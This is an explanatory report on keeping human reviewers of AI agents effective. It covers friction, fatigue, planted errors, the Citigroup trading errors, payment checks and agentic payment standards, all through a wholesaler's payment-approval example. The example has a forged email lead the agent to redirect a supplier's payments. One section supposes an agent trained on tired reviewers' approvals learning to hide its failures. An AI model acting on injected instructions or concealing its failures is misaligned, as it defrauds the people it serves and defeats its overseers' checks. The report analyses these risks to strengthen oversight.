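Asking people to explain themselves has had mixed results. In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), programming students answered reflection questions before or after getting a hint from an AI. Students who had to reflect first took part more often and gave more constructive answers, but were less satisfied with the hints. Neither order significantly changed how often students succeeded immediately afterwards. Specific questions drew better answers than open ones. When answering open questions, students often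 described the error without explaining its cause or how to fix it. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which questions that made people reason about a language model's answers helped them spot flawed claims.

Taking longer is not always a sign of better judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to resist wrong advice, but also more likely to reject correct advice. They may have taken longer because they were already doubtful. People also deferred to wrong advice more often when more was at stake, although this was only a trend. Yet Jarmak cites five experiments in which overreliance fell when errors had worse consequences or checking took less effort. A warning that a payment is large might therefore make the clerk either more careful or more reliant on the agent.

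### Empty answers, deadlines and habit

One objection is that reviewers will learn to type anything that gets them past the question. Jarmak raises this possibility and also warns that people may find another way to approve the work where nobody is measuring it, but offers no data on how often either happens. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people answered several questions about assumptions on average, though only one was compulsory. But they had only five tasks and could earn a bonus for good feedback. A clerk with two hundred payments to review has much less reason to write a thoughtful answer each time.

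Friction can also take time away from the cases that need it most. Suppose the clerk has two hours for her two hundred payments, and each payment now comes with a question that takes 20 seconds to answer. The questions take about 67 minutes. If ten difficult payments need five minutes each, she has about three minutes left to read the other 190. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made the errors caused by automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The wholesaler should therefore give the clerk more time when it adds questions, or ask fewer of them.

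These experiments also can't show whether the benefits last over weeks of reviewing. Buçinca and colleagues' study took people 15 minutes on average, and each person answered only 12 scored questions with each design. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour.

Srinivasan and Thomason found some evidence that constant prompts work less well than selective ones. They tested counter-explanations, in which the AI gives reasons why its own advice might be wrong. Showing these only when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% in those moments. Showing them every time helped less. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust even did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw them. The researchers suggest that people may read the explanations less closely when they always appear.

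### Asking less often, about something specific

These objections are weaker if friction appears only where it could change a decision. Buçinca and colleagues propose adding friction in a small fraction of cases, chosen by predicting where it would help. Jarmak would add it at the moment reviewers accept the AI's work, especially when they think they already understand the plan and are using the AI to go faster. People who are still exploring a problem already compare and reject options, so extra questions may only slow them down.

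It is hard to tell which of these a reviewer is doing. Jarmak suggests looking for signs such as very quick approvals, large changes, weak test evidence or irreversible actions. But a quick approval may come from an expert who knows the work well. The distinction comes from a study of 20 programmers using code suggestions, and Jarmak says it is untested for reviews of an agent's longer work.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments test selective friction more directly, but the software used trust ratings that participants gave after every question to decide when to step in. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, and none of their methods was accurate enough. A company is unlikely to ask its clerk for two hundred trust ratings a day. It could more easily use details of the payment to decide when to step in, for example by asking a question whenever a supplier's bank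 account has changed.

What the question asks also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues argue from their programming experiment that people need help recognising when the evidence in front of them cannot support their conclusion. A question can help by naming the evidence needed. For a change to access rights, Jarmak's example is to ask which boundary changed and which refused request shows that it is still closed. This is harder to answer without looking at the evidence than "Have you reviewed this?"

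Tests of selective friction have so far used quiz questions and diagnoses. Ghosh and colleagues included their questions about plans on every task, rather than selectively. No participant in any of these studies had to stop an agent from taking a real action.

### Two ways to approve the same payment

Suppose a forged email has led the wholesaler's agent to change the packaging supplier's bank account to the one ending 4471. A few hours later, the agent asks to pay the €14,200 invoice, and the clerk clicks "approve".

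In the first version, a window opens that reads "You are about to pay €14,200. Are you sure?" The clerk was already sure, and the window contains no new information, so she clicks "yes" and the money goes to the fraudster.

In the second version, the software detects that the account has changed since the last payment. It hides the new number and prompts her to enter the last four digits of the account number in the supplier's signed contract. She opens the contract and types 8826. These digits do not match the new number, so the software holds the payment even if she suspected nothing.

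The contract has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. If the clerk looked in the supplier database instead, she would find 4471 there too, because the agent had put it there. Hiding the number on the approval screen stops her from copying it. She also needs a button that sends the payment to a colleague when she cannot find the contract, because otherwise she might look for a way round the check. Jarmak likewise recommends an emergency bypass that records who used it, why, and what must happen afterwards. A supplier that really has changed banks will also fail the check, so someone then has to call the supplier on the phone number in the contract.

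If finding the contract takes three minutes and three payments a day go to changed accounts, the check takes nine minutes a day. Checking all two hundred payments would take ten hours. If the wholesaler already keeps the contract details in a system that the agent cannot edit, ordinary software can compare the digits, and the clerk needs to step in only when they differ. Neither version would catch the extra €1,800 on the invoice. To catch that, the software would have to prompt the clerk for the amount on the order.

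## Can a reviewer be kept alert over long periods?

The experiments on friction lasted about an hour at most, but the wholesaler's clerk will review payments every working day for years. Her attention will flag during long sessions, and errors are so rare that she may stop expecting them. Some remedies have worked in flight simulators, and airports use others. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies over months on people who review the work of AI agents.

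### Tiredness and rarity

People tend to miss more signals the longer they monitor for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps as time went on, and much of the increase came in the first half hour.

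An early explanation was that such work is too dull to keep people alert. Later research suggested that watching for something is hard and tires people. In a driving simulator, people spent 40 minutes looking out for hazards that a partly automated car might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, did worse when they had more to monitor, and reported a high workload. If the work is tiring and not just boring, giving reviewers more to do could make them even less alert.

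An approval prompt stays open until someone answers it, unlike a radar signal, which disappears if nobody is looking. A clerk approving payments therefore can't miss the prompt, but she can still overlook a problem with the payment. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 prompts caught far fewer dangerous commands than those early in a session, even though the prompts stayed open.

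Rarity also makes people miss problems, even when they are not tired. In X-ray screening, people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Suppose a clerk sees an invoice that is €1,800 higher than the order, and such differences are ten times as common among wrong invoices as among correct ones. The invoice would have a 91% chance of being wrong if half of all invoices were wrong, but only about a 5% chance if one in 200 were.

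So she has good reason to think the invoice is probably fine, but she should still spend two minutes checking it before she approves it, because there is a 5% chance of losing €1,800.

A more reliable agent can make it harder to keep a reviewer alert. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battlefield task in which people chose which enemy unit to engage, helped by software whose recommendations were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the software was wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further with the more reliable software.

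Accuracy did not fall in this way when the software supplied facts about the possible choices, such as distances, but recommended none of them and left people to make their own judgement. This is a reason to show the clerk the invoice, the order and the account history before she sees the agent's proposal to pay.

### Giving the task back

If passive monitoring is the problem, one remedy is to let the person do the work for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that handled the engines.

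In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been detecting too few failures took it over. The control groups never took it over. All the groups detected failures poorly during the first 40 minutes of automation. When the automation resumed after the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups with manual periods detected significantly more failures.

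That is a large benefit from ten minutes, since about 40 minutes of monitoring followed. But nobody in the experiment rested or did another task instead, so the improvement may have come from the change of activity and not from handling the engines. The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a job, so the clerk might need to match invoices by hand every hour or only once a week.

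Timing probably also matters. In a later simulation, 24 pilots flew an hour-long session that was demanding at the start and end and easier in the middle. One group took over the engine task during the easy phase and had help with steering during the hard ones. They detected more failures than a group that had neither measure. A third group, which received both measures at the wrong times, did no better than the group with neither. With eight pilots in each group and two measures changing together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the manual work. Still, the wholesaler would be wise not to schedule the clerk's hand-matched invoices for the busiest afternoon of the month.

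Evidence from other kinds of work also supports this. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 of systems that shift tasks between people and machines. These systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. The shifts included both giving people more help and giving them work back, so the result does not show that manual practice alone keeps people alert.

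### Planted errors in airport screening

Giving the task back only to people who need it requires a way to tell who is missing errors. Airports can tell by using threat image projection software, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. The screener then examines the bag again without the added picture.

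Planted pictures make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats. They also produce a record of how many each screener catches. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted pictures that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one.

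The researchers compared these records with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more planted pictures also caught more real items. The average detection rate for real items was 79%, and the researchers' model implies a rate of roughly 85% for a screener whose score on planted pictures was one standard deviation above average.

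Planted pictures can therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones. The study can't establish whether they also keep screeners alert, because it had no comparison group of screeners who didn't see them.

Screeners also caught a larger share of planted pictures than of smuggled items, so their scores on the pictures overstated how well they caught real ones. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, so some could stay in use for a long time.

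### How to measure a catch rate

The wholesaler could do the same by planting wrong payments among the agent's requests. If it plants 50 and the clerk catches 30, her measured catch rate is 60%. The usual margin of error for such a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136

or about 14 percentage points. Her true rate on errors like these is therefore likely to lie between 46% and 74%. That is enough to show that the checkpoint is worthwhile, since reviewing an average payment breaks even at a catch rate of 10%. It isn't enough to tell whether she has slipped from 60% to 50% since last month. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points.

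At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the clerk would see about six planted errors a day among her two hundred payments, so planting 50 would take nearly two weeks. The agent makes only about one real error a day, so six planted ones would make errors about seven times as common, and that may lead her to catch a larger share of them. If the wholesaler then stops planting errors, the 60% may no longer apply.

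Unrealistic errors distort the figure much more. Suppose half the planted payments go to suppliers that don't exist, and the clerk catches 95% of those. The other half resemble the agent's real mistakes, and she catches 45%. Her overall score is 70%, but the company should expect her to catch only 45% of real errors. The margin of error doesn't reveal this gap because it covers only chance, so planting more fake suppliers would narrow the margin without making the score more accurate.

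People may also learn to recognise the fakes instead of looking for errors. Buser and colleagues cite research at an international airport in which screeners thought about a third of the planted pictures looked artificial. At the wholesaler, the giveaway might be an invoice number in the wrong format. The best source of realistic errors is probably the agent's own past mistakes, such as trying to pay duplicate invoices.

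The software must block a planted payment if she approves it. It should also show her the genuine version afterwards, because that could contain a real error too. Airport screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it planted nothing there. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues advise airports not to replace covert tests with planted pictures. At the wholesaler, a covert test would involve a colleague sending the agent a forged email and checking whether the resulting payment reaches the bank's final approval, where the company can stop it.

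### Reminders to pay attention

Partly automated cars use a simpler remedy. The car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. If the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away for too long, the car reminds them to pay attention, more insistently if they ignore it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published two studies in 2024 of people who spent several weeks driving on ordinary roads in cars that remind the driver to pay attention. The drivers learned how the reminders worked. They responded sooner, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also fitted other activities around the reminders and did not necessarily get better at watching the road.

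A reminder can only respond to what the car can detect, and a hand on the wheel is easier to detect than whether the driver understands the traffic ahead. If the wholesaler's software displayed "Are you still reviewing?" every ten minutes, the clerk would soon learn to click "yes" without looking up. A planted error tests attention better because she has to read the payment to catch the error.

### Does supervising an agent wear down the supervisor?

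These remedies assume that a reviewer who regains her attention can still judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this in their position paper, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at finding evidence and noticing when something is wrong, and they need both skills to supervise it. Beginners may never acquire these skills.

Hallsworth cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of lost skill. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They put the aircraft into a stall and misread their instruments. He attributes these errors to a loss of skills they had not used for years, though a sudden emergency at night would be difficult for any crew.

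More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the AI, and found that doctors detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before.

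The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. The doctors were experienced, so the result is weak evidence about trainees. Most importantly for the clerk, the study measured how well doctors did the task alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. Their ability to do the task alone could decline more than their ability to catch mistakes.

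There is weaker evidence that reviewers of AI agents become less alert over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's actions. They also rely on self-reports, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These show that some people find the work deadening, but they don't measure how many errors those people miss as a result.

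### When approvals become training data

Tired reviewers could also affect the agent itself. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their output, and may count approvals as a sign that an agent did well. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, and training on those approvals makes the agent produce more such plans. The next reviewer then has less reason to think, so her approvals are even less informative.

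This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is used as a proxy for correct work but does not always match it. An agent might learn which mistakes reviewers rarely notice, and choose plans or explanations that hide its failures.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest the loop is possible but have not measured it. It also depends on developers training their models on approvals, so the clerk's decisions can't change the model in this way if the wholesaler's supplier never trains on them. But the wholesaler could create a similar loop itself if it relaxed its payment rules whenever the clerk approved enough payments in a row.

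Developers could use planted errors to weaken the loop by leaving out approvals from sessions in which the reviewer missed several of the errors. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before learning from them.

### Will people adapt, or better agents solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adjust to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a changing plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That may be true, but it could also mean that studies of today's reviewers may not describe people who have worked with agents for ten years.

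Better explanations and logs won't solve the whole problem, although others expect them to. Mitchell and colleagues partly share that expectation, and several of their own proposals improve the interface. But explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting, and no screen can cure the tiredness of reviewing all day. Two hundred payments could still exhaust the wholesaler's clerk, even if she had a perfect display.

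The most ambitious objection is that agents will become so well aligned with their users' wishes that they need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated this, that current rules require human oversight anyway, and that users' needs can conflict. They add that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those preferences come from worn-down reviewers. This last reply is strong against training that relies on human approval but weaker against methods that use less human feedback, although Mitchell and colleagues see the shift to such methods as a further loss of human correction.

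### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues would combine several remedies, because some of them work even when a reviewer doesn't realise that her judgement has slipped. A scheduled break happens whether or not she feels tired. These are their main proposals for keeping reviewers alert and in practice:

| Proposal | At the wholesaler | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | The software stops sending payments after an hour | No long-term test with agents |
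| Rotation | The clerk and a colleague swap jobs during the day | Airports do this routinely, but nobody has tested it with agents |
| Practice without AI | She matches ten invoices by hand each day | A short period of manual work helped in a flight simulator |
| Planted errors | The software adds wrong payments and records her answers | They predict performance at an airport, and Anthropic has used one per person to measure reviewers of an agent |
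| Tracking review time | A manager sees whether she speeds up while approving just as much | A warning sign, not a measure of errors caught |
| Tracking requests for evidence | A manager sees whether she opens more documents for larger payments | A new proposal with no test yet |
| Comparing the agent's style with signs of fatigue | Someone checks whether its summaries become more confident or easier to skim as she tires | A new proposal with no test yet |

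Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. A small wholesaler can't easily copy that. If only two people understand the accounts, moving one to different work gives the other more payments to review. Rotation also brings in someone who doesn't know what happened an hour ago, so each handover needs a short note about unresolved payments.

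Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises at once and keeping some hours free of supervision. This could help the clerk more than a reminder to concentrate. But he offers these limits as ideas to explore, and the right number of systems presumably depends on how much work each one gives her. One agent that sends two hundred payments could be more tiring to supervise than four that each send a weekly report.

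### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that records of how quickly a reviewer reads, how often she disagrees and which errors she misses are a form of workplace surveillance. An employer may collect them to improve checkpoints and later use them to decide whom to promote or dismiss. European rules already require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

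Such decisions need more data than a general check on the system. A manager who disciplines a clerk for missing three planted errors out of five is mostly reacting to luck. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects an individual, meaning that at least 80% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences rather than chance. At their airport, this took an average of 214 planted pictures per screener in each half-year. A clerk who saw six planted errors a day would need about seven weeks to see that many. The right number for clerks could be higher or lower, depending on how much they differ from each other.

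People also change their behaviour to suit the measure. Mitchell and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. If the wholesaler rewards long review times, the clerk can leave a payment open while she makes coffee. If it rewards refusals, she can refuse more legitimate payments. Planted errors are harder to game, but colleagues can warn each other about them. The wholesaler also has to count mistaken refusals, as with any catch rate. Buser and colleagues could not count false alarms at the airport, because the system did not separate them from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

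Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. This gives the clerk less reason to hide them than a penalty would. They also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, and not letting people review work if they benefit from its approval. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries should not approve urgent payments to suppliers.

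Paying reviewers for each error they catch becomes more expensive as agents improve. Hallsworth mentions research on this "contracting paradox", in which a more accurate AI costs more to supervise. Suppose careful reading would catch every error, but takes effort that the clerk values at €0.20 per payment. To make the effort worth her while, the bonus per error has to be at least €40 if one payment in 200 is wrong, and at least €400 if one in 2,000 is. If she reviews 200 payments a day and one is wrong, adding six planted errors would bring the bonus down to about €6, provided she can't tell which errors are planted.

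## What have extra verification steps achieved in finance?

Banks have required people to verify payments and trades since long before anyone supervised AI agents. Two large errors at Citigroup, a US bank, show how those steps can fail. Each time, people approved an absurd amount shown on their screens. The damage stayed small only because of automatic limits, or because someone looked at a different set of records.

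### Two people for one payment

A common rule requires one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, and the software prevents the same login from doing both. Banks call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. The second person may catch a mistake. The rule also makes theft harder, because a dishonest clerk who invents a supplier cannot pay it alone. An approver who never reads the payments defeats both aims, although a would-be thief can't be sure that the approver won't read them.

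Introducing an agent can halve the number of people who see each payment without anyone intending it. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk used to enter each payment and the finance manager approved it. If the agent now enters payments and the clerk approves them, the software still records two steps, but only one person has looked at each payment. The wholesaler could restore the second person's check for large payments by having the manager approve them after the clerk. It should also give the agent a login that can enter payments but not approve them.

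### Soft warnings and hard stops

Trading firms also run automatic checks, called pre-trade limits, on orders before they reach the market. A limit may apply to an order's value, its number of shares, or its size relative to a normal day's trading in that share. An order over the limit triggers either a soft warning, which the trader can dismiss, or a hard stop, which cancels the order and which the trader cannot override.

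Firms can set soft warnings close to the size of ordinary orders, because a trader with a good reason can carry on. But most of the warnings are then about orders that are fine, and traders may get used to dismissing them. A hard stop needs a limit that hardly any genuine order reaches, so it lets medium-sized mistakes through. If the wholesaler set a soft warning at €5,000 and a hard stop at €50,000, the €14,200 payment to the packaging supplier would trigger only the warning.

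### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which later fined the firm, describes the error. The order form had one box for the value of the basket (a group of shares traded together) and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

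The trader did check the size, but only in one field on the form, which normally displayed the basket's value. That morning the field's price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and continued, although other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The software then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were hard stops and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings without scrolling down. The soft warning about the basket's total value showed the total only as unavailable, because market data was missing. After the trader overrode the soft warnings, a final window displayed the value of the remaining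 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

This is what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard stops cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept orders, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
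| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Hard stops and automatic suspensions halted orders worth about $411 billion, or 93% of the basket, while the trader's confirmations halted none. The trading software was also spreading the sales over the day, which left time for someone to notice.

That someone was the trader, who looked at a separate risk system eleven minutes after placing the order, saw a large and fast-growing position in the wrong direction, and went back to find the mistake. Canceling the order took several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million.

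The teams monitoring such orders did not raise the alarm in time. The usual team was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none, and for part of that time it was answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

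The hard stops missed so much because they applied to each stock separately. They cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Nothing capped the basket's total value, though Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since 2013. The FCA concluded that a hard stop on the total would have cancelled the whole basket. The firm added one, at $4 billion, eleven days after the error.

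Even $4 billion is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed $580 million instead, the order would have passed the new hard stop. It would have triggered the soft warning for baskets above $100 million, but the outcome would have depended on whether the trader read it.

The regulators fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million, about £61.6 million in total, after discounts for settling early. Both criticised the warning window. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which had been criticising the firm's trading controls since 2018, wrote that traders could easily click through it. A shorter warning would have been better, but it might not have stopped the trader. The last confirmation was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader, who had already "checked" the size, accepted it.

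### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280, and two people missed the error, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report.

Four small payments to an account in Brazil had set off a check for possible sanctions violations. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the transaction approved it for processing the next day.

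A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the mistaken credit 90 minutes after it went through. The bank reversed it several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup said its controls had promptly found the error and would also have stopped any money from leaving.

The third employee was looking at the balances rather than the payment form, and may have been no more careful than the other two. The mistake appeared on the form as a string of zeros in a box that always contained zeros, but in the balances it was a sum far larger than any bank holds. The trader in 2022 likewise missed an error on the order form and then found it in a risk system.

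Both errors also happened when the normal tools were not working. In 2022 the price feed and a tool the trader could have used to build the basket were down. In 2024 the employee was working on an unfamiliar screen. An outage can both cause an error and weaken the check on it. If the wholesaler's purchasing system goes down, the clerk's approval screen will have no order amount to compare with the invoice. The software should then hold the payment, not just leave the line blank.

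Neither case shows how often second approvers catch errors, and the errors they correct don't make the news. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, but The Irish Times found no comprehensive public data on near misses because banks do not have to report them to regulators.

### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose each of two checkers catches 80% of errors. If they work independently, the second catches 80% of the 20% that the first missed, and only 4% of errors get through:

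0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the second checker follows the first, 20% get through, the same as with one checker. Most real pairs probably fall in between. For example, if the second checker examines half the payments and trusts the first on the rest, 12% get through.

Two people can also miss the same errors without copying each other. If three quarters of the errors are obvious enough that everyone catches them, and each checker has a 20% chance of catching each of the others, then each checker catches 80% overall. But the errors the first checker misses are all hard ones, so the pair lets 16% through.

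Having a partner may also make both people less careful, since each can assume the other will catch what she misses. If this lowers each person's catch rate from 80% to 55%, the pair lets about 20% through even when they work independently, so the company pays two people for the same result it got from one careful person.

For the wholesaler's average payment, the expected loss from errors is €10. A clerk who catches 80% of errors reduces that to €2. If a second review costs €1, the second person must catch at least half of what the clerk missed to break even. An independent checker saves €1.60, but the one who trusts the clerk half the time saves only €0.80, less than the review costs. For the €14,200 payment, the expected loss after the clerk's check is about €14, so even a weak second check pays for itself.

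A second login alone therefore doesn't make a second check independent. The manager should not see the clerk's decision first, and should work from other evidence, such as the supplier's contract. If both read the agent's summary of the same forged email, they are likely to make the same mistake. Hospitals face this problem when nurses double-check medicines.

### Friction for bank customers

Banks also slow down their customers, mainly to protect them from fraud. In a payee name check, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and reports a match, a near match or no match. UK banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. Both checks only warn the customer, who can still send the money.

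The check would help against the forged email that gave the packaging supplier's account as the one ending 4471, because the name comes from the other bank's records, which neither the forger nor the agent can edit. But a fraudster can open an account in a similar name, or say in the email that payments now go to a parent company. Genuine payments can also produce mismatches, for example when a business trades under a name that is not on its account.

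EU rules let business customers opt out of the check for payments they send in a batch. The wholesaler might want to opt out because it sends two hundred payments at once, but it would lose one of the few pieces of evidence that did not pass through the agent. It should also send any mismatch to the clerk rather than the agent, because the agent may accept the same forged email as an explanation.

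Banks can also delay payments. The UK's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. Some banks delay certain payments even without suspicion, such as large transfers or first payments to a new recipient. Unlike a 30-second pause, a wait of a day or more gives new information time to arrive. The real supplier may ring to ask about its money, or the customer may mention the payment to someone who recognises the scam.

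A delay inconveniences people making genuine payments, so it works best when the bank targets payments that are likely to be fraudulent. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of €5,000 each, and the wait leads 40% of the fraud victims to cancel. If 50 of the payments are fraudulent, the bank prevents €100,000 of losses and delays 950 genuine payments, saving about €105 for each genuine payment delayed. If only five are fraudulent, it saves about €10. That might still justify delaying a birthday present, but not a deposit on a house.

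The actual effects of these checks are harder to establish. If fraud falls after a bank introduces a check, that does not show the check caused the fall, because criminals may have moved to other banks or the bank may have changed several things at once. A fair test would apply the check to a random share of similar payments, then count the frauds it stopped and the genuine payments that customers abandoned or sent late.

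### Recording consent to an agent's purchase

Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google launched in September 2025, replaces that click with signed digital records called mandates. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for sign-in standards, is developing common specifications that draw on AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent.

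If the user is present, the agent puts together a basket and the merchant signs it. The basket then appears on a screen that AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a "trusted surface", which ordinary software must control with no language model involved. The user approves the basket there, which creates two mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a code calculated from the basket's contents, so they no longer match the basket if anyone changes an item or a price.

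A user who will be absent approves conditions instead of a basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first states its interpretation of the request. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and signs "open" mandates that contain the conditions and identify the agent's digital key. AP2 recommends that the open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its key, and the merchant and payment companies use ordinary code to check the purchase against the conditions.

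A merchant can still require the user to confirm the purchase if it is unsure it can meet the request, perhaps because the user did not name a specific product. The card issuer can also demand further proof of identity, as it can with an ordinary online purchase.

A price ceiling in an open mandate works like a hard stop, because the merchant's software will refuse a higher price whatever reason the agent gives. To stop an agent from using one permission to approve several purchases that are each within the limit, AP2 also forbids it to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one.

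Other conditions are harder to enforce. In another example from the documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but someone has to define which seats count as close. If the agent leaves the seating condition out of the mandate, the merchant can't check it, and the user can catch the omission only when the agent repeats the task back. The specification doesn't cover how the agent turns a request into a mandate.

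In a dispute, the mandates can show what the user approved and whether the purchase matched it but, like the click on "OK" at Citigroup, they can't show that the user read what they approved.

Card companies want similar records. EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised the agent to do. These schemes are of limited use to the wholesaler for now if it pays its suppliers by bank transfer. AP2's first version supports cards, and real-time bank transfers are planned for later.

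### What regulators have said about human approval

US and UK regulators have warned about agents that act without human approval, but their guidance mostly lets firms decide which actions need approval. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published a list of risks from AI agents. The first was agents acting "without human validation and approval", and the second was agents exceeding what the user had authorised or intended.

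*FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, lists the monitoring that FINRA described for generative AI, including logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use, and having people regularly check for errors and bias. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, adapted quality testing, or both. On that reading, a broker that tests its system well enough might not need a person to approve every action.

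Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokerage firms are already exploring agents that choose and carry out trades, with differing amounts of human oversight. Ruppert adds that these observations create no new requirements and that existing rules still apply.

The FCA, the UK regulator, set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. They must understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. Citigroup's 2022 error illustrates why stress matters, since it happened while a data feed was down and the monitoring team was on leave.

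The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. A bank has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should consider whether to accept agents' payment instructions and what it might owe if a payment goes wrong. More detailed rules may follow, because the regulator is planning a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

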